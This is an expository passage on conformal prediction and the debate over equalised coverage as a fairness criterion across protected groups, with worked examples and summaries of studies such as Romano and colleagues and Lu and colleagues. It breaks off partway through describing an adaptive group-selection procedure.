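# Equalised coverage as a fairness criterion in conformal classification, and the case that it is inequitable

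## Prediction sets, coverage and what fairness between groups can mean

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of possible answers. The user picks a rate in advance, say 90%, and the method builds sets that contain the correct answer at that rate. Equalised coverage is a fairness criterion that requires the same rate in every protected group, so sets that contain the correct answer for 90% of all patients must also do so for 90% of women and 90% of men. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed the criterion in *With Malice Towards None*, and most later work on fair conformal prediction accepted it. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave prediction sets to people making decisions and found that equalising coverage made the benefit more unequal between groups. The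 two sides disagree about what should be equal between groups.

### From a classifier's output to a set

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into a fixed list of labels, such as a list of diagnoses. For each case it outputs one number between 0 and 1 per label, and the numbers add up to 1. This section calls these outputs (softmax scores) probabilities, but they are not guaranteed to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that a model may have overfitted its training data, in which case an output of 0.9 need not mean that the label is right nine times in ten.

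Conformal prediction corrects for this with fresh data. The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, building on work by Vovk, Gammerman and others from the late 1990s. It needs a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training, and a few hundred are usually enough. The procedure has three steps.

1. Compute a nonconformity score for each calibration case. This is a number for how badly a label fits the case according to the model, and the simplest choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
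2. Choose a tolerable error rate α, sort the n scores, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean "round up".)
3. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 calibration scores and α is 0.1. Then 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, say 0.85. For a new case, the model gives the four labels probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Their scores are 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. The prediction set contains the first two labels because only their scores are below 0.85.

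Under the same threshold, if the model assigned 0.92 to one label and little to the rest, the result would be a singleton, a set with exactly one label. If the probabilities were 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, the set would include all four labels, and the user would learn only that the model cannot distinguish between them. A large set is therefore a sign of high uncertainty.

### What the 90% refers to

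The method guarantees that the prediction set for a new case contains the true label with probability at least 1−α. It assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption, as does sampling without replacement from a finite pool.

The proof pools the 19 calibration scores with the score of the new case's true label and assumes that no two of the 20 are equal. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 20. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the coverage for n calibration scores without ties as ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1), which exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

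This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor classifier reaches the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, each set is a random sample of the labels, just large enough to include the true one at the required rate.

Exchangeability is still a real restriction. A hospital that calibrates on last year's patients loses the guarantee if its mix of patients then changes. In a statistics blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica complains that some medical papers describe the nonconformity score as if it could detect such a change, which it cannot. Some extensions preserve coverage under some kinds of change, but their users have to specify in advance which kinds.

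The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. The long-run coverage of any one threshold may be somewhat above or below the target. Under the formula in Angelopoulos and colleagues, the standard deviation of that coverage is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 independently drawn calibration cases and 1.3 points with 499. Coverage is therefore less predictable with a small calibration set, which matters whenever a small group needs its own threshold.

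For fairness, it matters more that the 90% is an average over everyone to whom the classifier applies. Statisticians call this marginal coverage because the guarantee holds for the population as a whole, but not necessarily for each group within it. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each share one threshold, an approach called pooled calibration. If the true label scores at or below the threshold for 960 people in the first group and 840 in the second, coverage is 96% in the first and 84% in the second. Overall coverage is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%, but 160 of the 200 people whose sets miss the true label belong to the second group.

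Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives an example in which a stated error rate of 5% averages 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both could be unhappy with the stated rate. An overall rate allows any split between groups that averages to it. At 90% overall coverage, a group that makes up a tenth of the population could have no coverage at all if everyone else had 100%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients on average but for none of those under 25.

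Coverage can differ between groups because a minority group is thinly represented in the training data, which makes the model less accurate for its members or its probabilities further off. Cresswell and colleagues give this as the typical case. The choice of score also matters. One minus the probability of the true label produces the smallest sets on average, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates it tends to undercover hard subgroups and overcover easy ones. As a remedy, they describe a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. This often helps, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular group.

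### Why the guarantee cannot reach each individual

A patient would presumably prefer 90% coverage for people exactly like her to 90% coverage for all the clinic's patients. No method can provide coverage for people exactly like her in a useful form without further assumptions about the population. Vovk proved a version of this result for classification, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof whose idea is easy to follow.

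When features include continuous measurements, most patients have an exact combination of features that will practically never occur twice. For any such patient and any label, however implausible, we can imagine a second population, almost identical to the real one, in which a minute fraction of cases have exactly those features and that label. A sample of ordinary size would almost certainly contain none of these cases, so no procedure could use it to distinguish the two populations. Yet a guarantee of coverage for each combination of features, made without assumptions about the population, must hold in both. The procedure must therefore include each label in this patient's prediction set with probability at least 1−α, however implausible the label is.

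The prediction set therefore contains, on average, at least a share 1−α of all labels, which is 3.6 of the four in the example above. A procedure that ignored the data and returned the full list nine times out of ten, and an empty set the tenth time, would do as well. A procedure with this guarantee gives sets that are just as useless in well-behaved populations as in contrived ones, because it cannot rule out the contrived ones.

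Researchers have looked for a guarantee that is weaker than individual coverage but still useful. They can approach individual coverage as the sample grows if they assume that the relation between features and outcomes changes smoothly, but conformal prediction was appealing because it needed no such assumption. Barber and colleagues instead tried requiring coverage in every conceivable subgroup above a certain size. Suppose the target is 95% in any subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude method is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%, since even if all the remaining errors fell on one such subgroup, its error rate would be no more than 5%. Sets at 99.5% are generally very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that, for predictions of a numerical quantity, no method does essentially better.

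Every valid conformal method gives most individuals some minimum coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1−δ of cases have individual coverage of 1−α/δ or more. At α = 0.1, this means at least 80% coverage for at least half of cases, or at least 50% for at least four-fifths. The bound is too loose to reassure any particular person. It is a mistake to claim that conformal prediction gives each patient a personal measure of uncertainty, as does a commentary Jessica found in *Nature Medicine*. The set depends on the patient's own features, but the 90% is not the probability that this patient's set contains the true label.

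The usual compromise is to guarantee coverage within groups. If the user specifies the groups beforehand and each has enough calibration cases, setting a separate threshold for each group (group-wise calibration) guarantees 90% coverage within each one, again assuming only exchangeability. The guarantee is still an average, but over a smaller and more relevant set of cases.

### Protected groups and two ideas of fairness

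The mathematics works for any division of the population, whether by blood type or by race, but the reasons for singling out some groups are legal and ethical. Protected groups are defined by characteristics on which decision-makers may not discriminate. For the United States, Romano and colleagues list sex, race, age, disability, colour, creed, national origin, religion and genetic information.

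Fairness between such groups can be procedural, which concerns how a system makes its predictions, or substantive, which concerns what happens to people as a result. Equalised coverage is procedural because it concerns a property of the sets. Cresswell and colleagues state the objection to it as "Coverage is not an outcome". *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that reaches 90% coverage in every demographic group but returns compact sets for one group and much larger, less usable ones for another. If people then use the sets to make decisions, the first group may gain far more accuracy than the second. The example shows only that equal coverage does not prevent such differences in size. Whether it tends to produce them is a question for a later section.

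The distinction between formal and substantive equality is older than conformal prediction. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) defines formal equality as judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, and substantive equality as examining the social hierarchies around that moment and trying to undo them. On that view, equal gains in accuracy from a decision aid would still be a rather narrow goal, but this is mostly what "substantive" refers to in the conformal literature.

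Nor is this the first time that plausible fairness criteria have collided. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, the tool had classed Black defendants as high-risk 1.9 times as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high-risk label signified about the same probability of reoffending for both. Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how, with an identity that holds in any group:

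FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend, and PPV is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders not labelled high-risk. In the COMPAS data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV were 60% and FNR 30% in both groups, FPR would have to be about 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. When base rates differ, groups with equal PPV cannot have both equal FPR and equal FNR.

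Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They required that a given score correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, and that the average score be equal across groups both for people who go on to reoffend and for people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Neither theorem determines which criterion to give up, and Chouldechova insists that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

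These theorems do not apply directly to equalised coverage. Group-wise calibration can bring every group's coverage to about 90% whatever the base rates are, so the criterion can always be met on its own. In conformal prediction, equal coverage conflicts with equal set size when the model is wrong more often about one group than another, which can happen even when the base rates are identical.

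## Why equal coverage was proposed in 2019

Romano and colleagues, four statisticians at Stanford and the University of Chicago, began with examples of models that work better for some groups than for others. One was the COMPAS dispute. In another, from 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that infer gender from a photograph and found them more accurate for men than for women, and for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin. Researchers had also found that models predicting dropout from online courses sometimes perform noticeably differently for men and women. In medicine, two genetic databases that clinicians widely use are biased towards variants found in Europeans because most studies recruited Europeans, so risk predictions that rely on them are more accurate for people of European descent.

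Such gaps can arise without prejudice or careless data collection. Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease, is about 100 times more common in infants of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry than in non-Jewish infants, and a model may perform differently in the two groups for that reason alone. Romano and colleagues wanted a method that would be useful whatever the cause of the gap.

### The trouble with equalising decisions

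Most fairness criteria at the time required parity: some statistic about a model's predictions had to be equal across groups. In parole decisions, the statistic might be the share of deserving prisoners whom a tool marks as unsafe to release. In lending, it might be the share of applicants approved.

Romano and colleagues list four problems with this approach. Developers usually can't guarantee parity from a finite sample, especially when the outcome or a protected attribute such as age is continuous. The measures generally conflict, as Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues had proved. The right measure also depends on the context. For example, Tay-Sachs is so rare among non-Jewish infants that one would expect a model to detect a smaller share of their cases, and forcing the detection rates to be equal would make predictions less accurate. Finally, parity can harm the people it is supposed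 to protect.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make this last point in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, using pretrial detention in Broward County, Florida, as an example. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so judges should detain anyone whose risk of committing one is above 25%. In the county's data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. Under a single threshold, the false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom the court detains) is therefore higher for Black defendants.

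The least harmful way to equalise the two rates is to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (The paper swaps the groups when it gives these figures, but the explanation that follows makes the intended order clear.) White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% then go to jail, although by assumption the benefit does not justify jailing them, and Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31% go free. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, much of the harm from those releases falls on Black communities.

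A developer can even equalise false positive rates by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into ever larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average score. As the scores moved towards the overall average, which was below the 25% threshold, fewer people exceeded the threshold and the false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores were barely better than chance, with a randomly chosen reoffender scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76%.

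They recommended separating the statistical problem of estimating risk from the policy problem of deciding what to do about it. If an algorithm correctly estimates that a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a violent crime, a court still has to decide whether to detain the person, release them or arrange rehabilitation. Policymakers might also set a higher risk threshold for detaining single parents, because detaining them does more social harm. Both decisions require the best available estimate of risk, which an algorithm constrained to satisfy parity typically does not provide.

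Romano and colleagues adopted this separation and addressed only the statistical side. Corbett-Davies and Goel had also asked researchers to judge algorithms by their real consequences, such as their effects on public safety and the number of people in jail, and to run randomised trials where possible. The 2019 paper did not follow this advice, but Cresswell and colleagues did five years later, when they tested equalised coverage on people making decisions.

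### An equally reliable statement of uncertainty

Statisticians who leave policy to others can still tell decision-makers how much to trust a prediction. Romano and colleagues argue that this information should be equally reliable for every group. In their running example, a university wants to predict applicants' grades after two years of study. The admissions office receives a range for each applicant instead of a single number, and the ranges must contain the true grade 90% of the time in every group.

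Suppose an officer sees a predicted range of 3.1 to 3.5 with a stated coverage of 90%, but the actual coverage for applicants from one group is only 75%. The officer will trust the prediction too much for those applicants and cannot detect the problem from the range. Using a separate threshold for each group widens the ranges for the under-covered group until they reach 90% coverage, so the officer can see that the model's predictions for that group are less precise. Romano and colleagues regard this as a main advantage of their criterion, especially when one group supplied most of the training data and the model fits the others poorly.

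The method also avoids the first problem with parity measures, because its guarantee holds in finite samples. Developers can still train one model on everybody's data, because only the calibration step treats groups separately. Romano and colleagues consider the shared model itself a form of equal treatment.

Equalised coverage is still a parity measure, since it requires an error rate to be equal across groups, but it constrains the statement of uncertainty and leaves the decision open. In the March 2020 revision of the paper, Romano and colleagues contrast it with equalised odds, which requires both kinds of error in a yes-or-no prediction to be equally common in all groups. They note that to satisfy equalised odds, a developer has to change the predictions for at least one group, which may be far from desirable.

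### The medical-expenditure study

Romano and colleagues tested the method on the 2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, an American survey of how much health care people use. Their data covered 15,656 people (9,640 non-white and 6,016 white), with 139 features such as age, health status and type of insurance. The outcome was a score based on visits to doctors, hospitals and so on, which they put on a logarithmic scale because its distribution was highly skewed. This is a regression problem, so the method returns an interval, and the interval's length is the counterpart of set size in classification.

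They first looked at the errors of a neural network trained on both groups. Among non-white people, 51% used no more care than the network predicted, compared with 45% of white people. The errors were also more spread out for white people. With the most extreme 5% at each end left out, they ranged from −1.25 to 1.83 for white people and from −1.04 to 1.59 for non-white people. To contain 90% of outcomes in each group, the intervals must therefore be longer for white people.

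Next they built intervals with a 90% target in six ways. They repeated the experiment on 40 random splits of the data, with 80% for training and calibration and 20% for testing, and Romano and colleagues report these averages:

| Type of interval | Calibration | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | Pooled | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.907 | 2.907 |
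| Fixed margin | Group-wise, joint model | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.738 | 3.150 |
| Fixed margin | Group-wise, separate models | 90.3% | 90.1% | 2.764 | 3.182 |
| Quantile regression | Pooled | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.530 | 3.081 |
| Quantile regression | Group-wise, joint model | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.527 | 3.102 |
| Quantile regression | Group-wise, separate models | 90.4% | 90.0% | 2.567 | 3.203 |

The fixed-margin method adds the same allowance for error to every prediction. Under pooled calibration, it gave everyone an interval of length 2.907, which was longer than necessary for non-white people and too short for white people. Group-wise calibration with a joint model brought coverage close to 90% in both groups, but it made intervals 15% longer for white people than for non-white people. If the logarithm is the natural one, the upper end of the group-wise interval is about 15 times the lower end for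 a non-white person and about 23 times for a white person (after adding one to each score).

However, the lengths were equal at the start because the method used a single fixed margin, which gives everybody the same length even if the errors in one group are more spread out. Quantile regression avoids this by estimating a low and a high percentile of the outcome for each person, so intervals can be longer for people whose use of care is harder to predict. With a score based on quantile regression, pooled calibration alone gave nearly equal coverage, at 90.5% and 89.4%, and the intervals already differed in length. Group-wise calibration of the joint model then changed the average lengths by less than 1%. The effect of equalising coverage on length therefore depends heavily on the score.

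Separate models for the two groups produced longer intervals than a joint model, which supports the decision to train on everyone. The study is less useful for understanding the later dispute because the white group received the longer intervals. Critics of equalised coverage worry most about the opposite case, in which people whom a model already serves badly also get the least informative predictions.

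### Are unequal lengths unfair?

Romano and colleagues anticipated the complaint that unequal lengths are themselves unfair. In the 2019 version they reply that a difference in length shows that the model has less information about one group, and that users ought to know this. They say developers should find out why. The developers may have too little data on that group, or may have chosen features that happen to be informative about another group. They can then collect more data, look for better features or improve the algorithm.

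The 2019 version also suggests that intervals with both equal coverage and equal length might be "a landmark of truly 'fair' treatment". Finding unequal lengths would be a reason to collect more data. On this view, equal coverage is available immediately and equal length is a further goal to work towards.

In the March 2020 revision, Romano and colleagues removed the sentence about the landmark and added a warning against assuming that a fair procedure must produce intervals of equal length. They still recommend better data, and give the example of genetic risk scores, which would be much more effective if the samples reflected the diversity of the population. But they now add that better data cannot close some gaps, because privacy or cost may rule out a large enough sample from a minority, or the outcome may vary more in one group.

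Equal interval lengths would then be artificial. In the medical data, for instance, an analyst could lengthen the intervals for non-white people from 2.738 to 3.150, but this would only make the predictions about them less precise. Romano and colleagues think users and policymakers should take part in any such choice, and data analysts should not make it alone.

In the revision, Romano and colleagues base this position on a distinction between what a method must achieve and what is only desirable. In hypothesis testing, statisticians usually first limit the false positive rate, then try to make the test as sensitive as possible. Romano and colleagues likewise treat equal coverage as a requirement. They consider equal length desirable, but say analysts should not pursue it without weighing the drawbacks.

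They do not claim that coverage is the right requirement everywhere. For parole, they suggest that the most important error to avoid is denying freedom to a deserving person, and that the probability of this error should stay below a chosen limit in every group. That limit applies to the decision itself, so their argument for equalised coverage applies mainly where the user needs a prediction interval. The article was published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2020 under the slightly different title *With Malice Toward None*.

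### From intervals to sets of labels

Romano and colleagues dealt only with numerical outcomes, but noted that the idea extends easily to labels. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) applied it to diagnosis, using the score that adds up label probabilities and a separate threshold for each group of patients.

The proposal's reasons for preferring equal coverage to other fairness measures were clinical. Rates of disease differ between groups, so forcing diagnosis rates to be equal could lead to worse care. Doctors also need to avoid different errors in different situations. Before giving a clot-dissolving drug to a stroke patient, for example, they must rule out bleeding in the brain, because the drug would make it worse. A prediction set lets the doctor judge which errors to avoid, and it resembles the differential diagnosis that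 doctors already use, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

The "field survey with clinicians" mentioned in the abstract consisted of interviews with four clinicians from a large hospital system, lasting 30 to 90 minutes each. One advised against showing radiologists exact percentages and preferred a few verbal categories, such as "highly confident" or "uncertain". Another wanted dashboards that would let hospitals check algorithms for bias by age and race. Lu and colleagues report no comment from any of the four on whether coverage should be equal between groups, so the interviews give some guidance on how to present uncertainty but little support for the criterion.

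The main fairness experiment used 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, with skin types on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest. To measure disparity, Lu and colleagues added up the differences in coverage between all pairs of skin types and divided by the number of types. With a 90% target, pooled calibration gave a coverage disparity of 0.026, or about one percentage point for an average pair. Separate thresholds for each skin type reduced it to 0.024 but nearly tripled the disparity in set size, from 3.5 to 9.7. With a 50% target, the coverage disparity was larger, and separate thresholds reduced it from 0.059 to 0.045 while doubling the disparity in set size from 1.4 to 2.8.

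Lu and colleagues interpreted the change in set sizes much as Romano and colleagues had interpreted unequal lengths, and concluded that separate calibration better describes the uncertainty in each group. The sets were largest for patients with the lightest and the darkest skin. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be because lesions on lighter skin were more often malignant and the darkest skin type made up only about 4% of the images. As Cresswell and colleagues later pointed out, the study did not test the sets with doctors, so it could not show whether such large differences in size would affect diagnoses. Lu and colleagues presented the work in February 2022 at AAAI, a large artificial-intelligence conference.

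Equal coverage was becoming textbook material around the same time. The tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates includes a section on "group-balanced" conformal prediction, and its example is a medical classifier whose coverage should be correct for all racial and ethnic groups. Researchers also brought conformal methods into the debate about criminal justice, though equal coverage was not always their main criterion. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, adjusted a risk tool so that it treated members of a disadvantaged class as if they belonged to an advantaged one. They used prediction sets and tables of errors to evaluate the fairness of the result.

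In 2024 Cresswell and colleagues wrote that researchers "broadly have accepted" equal coverage as fair. One of the sentences they quote is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is about classes of outcome rather than groups of people. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes prediction sets with equal coverage as "effectively 'fair'" towards the different labels, including rare ones, but equal coverage for each diagnosis does not guarantee equal coverage for each race or sex.

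Other papers support the claim more directly. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) calls equalised coverage "seminal", though it proposes an alternative. In *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, Zhou and Sesia (2024) seek a compromise between informative predictions and fairness, by which they mean equal coverage for the groups most in need of protection. The criterion remained in use after Cresswell and colleagues published their experiments. In 2026 Liu and colleagues, who criticise it, still described coverage within groups as the common way to formulate fairness for prediction sets. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) presents equalised coverage as a "pragmatic compromise" for protecting groups specified in advance.

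## How coverage is equalised, and for which groups

The procedure for equalising coverage is older than the fairness criterion. Vovk and others described it in 2003 as Mondrian conformal prediction, because it divides cases into groups that do not overlap, like the rectangles in Mondrian's paintings. Romano and colleagues applied it to protected groups. This simple form works well for a few large groups. Much of the later research deals with people who belong to several groups at once, or with groups that nobody listed in advance.

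### One threshold per group

Group-wise calibration repeats the threshold step of conformal prediction for each group:

1. Train one classifier on everybody's data and choose a nonconformity score.
2. Sort the calibration cases by group and compute the score of each case's true label.
3. In each group a, which has n_a calibration cases, take the ⌈(n_a+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new case, look up the person's group and keep every label whose score is at or below that group's threshold.

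Suppose a clinic has calibration data on 199 women and 49 men, and α is 0.1. The women's threshold is the 180th smallest of their scores, since 200 × 0.9 = 180, and the men's is the 45th smallest of theirs. Say these thresholds are 0.80 and 0.93. If the four labels in the earlier example, with scores of 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, are diagnoses, a woman with this output receives the first two. A man with the same output receives the first three, because the men in the calibration set had higher scores.

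The proof for pooled calibration also works inside one group. If a new patient from group a is exchangeable with the n_a calibration cases from that group and no two scores are equal, the score of his true label is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n_a + 1. Coverage is therefore ⌈(n_a+1)(1−α)⌉/(n_a+1), and since rounding up adds less than one to the numerator:

1−α ≤ coverage in group a ≤ 1−α + 1/(n_a+1)

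Romano and colleagues prove both bounds for regression intervals. (A lemma in the 2019 version has α where it should have 1−α, but the theorem is right.) The lower bound also holds when scores are tied, but the upper bound may not. If everyone in a group had the same score, for example, coverage in that group would be 100%.

Equalised coverage guarantees each group a minimum level of coverage, but actual coverage can still differ between groups. With 15 calibration cases, the threshold is the 15th smallest score and coverage is 15/16, or 93.75%. With 999 cases, coverage is exactly 90%. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may differ in this way, and rely on the upper bound to keep the differences small.

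The proof for each group uses only that group's cases, so coverage within groups also holds when the mix of groups changes. If more men start attending the clinic, the men's threshold remains valid as long as the new male patients resemble the old ones.

### What small groups cost

At α = 0.1, a group with 8 calibration cases has no finite threshold. The threshold is normally the kth smallest score, where k is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 rounded up to 9, but the group has only eight scores. The procedure therefore sets the threshold to infinity and includes every label in every prediction set, which gives the group 100% coverage but no information about which label is correct.

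Zhou and Sesia describe the same procedure in terms of p-values, which makes the reason clearer. A label's p-value is roughly the share of cases, including the new one, that fit the model no better than that label does. The set keeps every label with a p-value of at least α. With eight calibration cases, no p-value can be lower than 1/9, or about 11%, so at 90% coverage (α = 10%) the procedure cannot exclude any label. To exclude any, a group needs at least 9 calibration cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With exactly 9 cases, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores, so one unusual case can determine the sets for the whole group.

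Larger groups have finite thresholds, but their coverage still varies with the calibration sample. With 99 independently drawn cases, long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and about 6% of samples give coverage below 85%. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point. If two groups have 99 cases each, the difference between their coverage rates has a standard deviation of about 4 points, even though the procedure treats them identically.

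Group-wise calibration therefore removes systematic differences in coverage but adds some noise. This is worthwhile when the pooled threshold gives one group much lower coverage, as in the earlier example with 96% and 84%, but not when pooled coverage is already almost equal and the groups are small. In some experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, group-wise calibration even widened the gap in realised coverage.

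### Using the protected attribute

The clinic must know the patient's group to choose the right threshold. Romano and colleagues concede that their method requires data on protected attributes, which the law sometimes forbids decision-makers to know or use. They argue that ignoring an attribute does not prevent discrimination and that using it may be necessary for equitable treatment.

Their example, from Corbett-Davies and Goel, is that a woman is usually less likely than a man with a comparable record to commit another violent offence. Gender-neutral risk scores can therefore overestimate women's risk and encourage unnecessarily harsh decisions. Some jurisdictions, such as Wisconsin, have adopted gender-specific tools for this reason. The example supports using sex to predict risk, and the case for using it to set a threshold is similar. But this argument doesn't help developers whose records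 don't include sex or who are barred by local law from using it.

### Why listing every intersection fails

Coverage could be right for women and for people over 65 but wrong for women over 65. One remedy, which Zhou and Sesia call exhaustive equalised coverage, is to calibrate separately for every combination of attributes. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 groups.

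Zhou and Sesia tried this on Nursery, a public dataset of 12,960 applications to nursery schools. A classifier predicted each application's priority, which had four possible labels. They treated five features as potentially sensitive: the parents' occupation (3 values), number of children (4), finances (2), social conditions (3) and health (3). Combining these values gives 216 groups.

With 1,000 cases, half of them used for calibration, each group had an average of 2.3 calibration cases, and the sets contained an average of 3.997 of the four labels. With 5,000 cases, the average rose to 11.6 calibration cases per group, and the sets shrank to an average of 1.342 labels. But the sets for families in one occupation category, which Zhou and Sesia had deliberately reduced to a tenth of its original size, still contained all four labels. Exhaustive calibration therefore gives the least information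 about people in the rarest groups, who may be the people it should protect.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

An alternative is to require coverage for women, for men, for over-65s and so on, but not for every combination. Group-wise calibration cannot do this directly, because a woman over 65 would have two thresholds. Barber and colleagues proposed building a set for each of her groups and giving her the union. If the groups share a common score, this means using the higher of her two thresholds. Every woman's set then includes all the labels within the women's threshold, so women have at least 90% coverage, as does every other group.

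The disadvantage is that a union can only add labels. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, point out that this method systematically over-covers. They instead fit a single threshold that varies with group membership. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) gives it in this form:

g(x) = a₀ + Σ a_h h(x)

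Here h(x) is 1 if the person belongs to group h and 0 otherwise. If the base a₀ is 0.80 and the adjustments are 0.04 for women and 0.07 for over-65s, a woman over 65 has a threshold of 0.91.

The method chooses these numbers by quantile regression, which minimises a penalty called the pinball loss. At 90% coverage, the penalty is 0.9 per unit for a calibration score above its threshold and 0.1 per unit for one below. Raising the adjustment for women slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.9 per unit for each woman whose score is above the threshold and increases it by 0.1 per unit for each woman whose score is below. At the minimum these effects balance, so nine women are below the threshold for each one above, apart from the few exactly on it. Coverage among the women in the calibration data is then about 90%. The same holds for every other group at once, however much the groups overlap.

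Coverage can still be lower on new cases, because the regression fits only the calibration data. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found in simulations that such regressions can severely undercover even with fairly large samples. To correct this, for each candidate label they add the new case with that label's score, refit the regression, and keep the label if its score is at or below the fitted threshold. The true label's score then has the same role in the fit as the calibration scores, so exchangeability applies.

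For any finite list of groups 𝒢, whether or not they overlap, this procedure guarantees coverage in each group G of at least 1−α and at most

1−α + |𝒢| / ((n+1) P(G))

where |𝒢| is the number of groups, n is the number of calibration cases and P(G) is the group's share of the population. Suppose the groups are women, men, under-65s and over-65s, each with half the population, and n is 999. Coverage in each group is then between 90% and 90.8%. With 100 groups and a group that makes up 5% of the population, the upper limit exceeds 100% and is no use. A randomised version achieves exactly 1−α in every group, but the same patient could receive different sets on two runs.

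These rates are again averages over calibration samples. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives a guarantee for the particular sample a developer has, using a procedure that is simpler and needs less computation than that of Gibbs and colleagues. With high probability, coverage in every group falls short of the target by at most a margin inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. The basic bound is very loose. With ten groups and 10,000 calibration cases, the margin for a group with a tenth of the population is more than 100 percentage points. The paper then tightens the bound.

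Other methods allow different kinds of groups or data. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) deals with finite but possibly very large collections of groups. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, allow groups that depend on the true label as well as on features, and people who belong to a group only with some probability. Probabilistic membership could help when records contain an estimate of someone's ethnicity rather than the person's own answer. Bastani and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, drop the exchangeability assumption and deal with cases that arrive one at a time in any order. Their "multivalid" sets have the right coverage within each group and at each level of the threshold.

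These methods can lower a fitted threshold as well as raise it, so unlike a union, they can shrink the sets of a group that had too much coverage. However, they guarantee coverage only for the groups on the list. Suppose younger women, older women, younger men and older men are equally numerous. If coverage is 100% for younger women and older men but 80% for older women and younger men, it is 90% for women, men, younger people and older people. A 90% guarantee for each of those four broader groups therefore holds, although half the population has 80% coverage.

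### Selecting the under-covered attribute

Zhou and Sesia start from the observation that a pooled threshold often serves most groups well enough. Their method, adaptively fair conformal prediction (AFCP), looks for the attribute with the worst-covered group and calibrates on that attribute alone. For each new case it works as follows:

1. Assume that the new case has label y, and add it to the calibration data.
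2. Treat each case in turn as if it were new, build its set from all the others with a pooled threshold, and record whether the set misses its label.
3. For each sensitive attribute, find the group with the highest rate of misses.
4. Take the attribute with the highest such rate and test whether the rate is significantly above α. If it is, select the attribute, and otherwise select none.
5. Build a set for the new case using only calibration cases that share its value of the selected attribute.
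6. Repeat these steps for every possible label y, and return the union of all the resulting sets and the ordinary pooled set.

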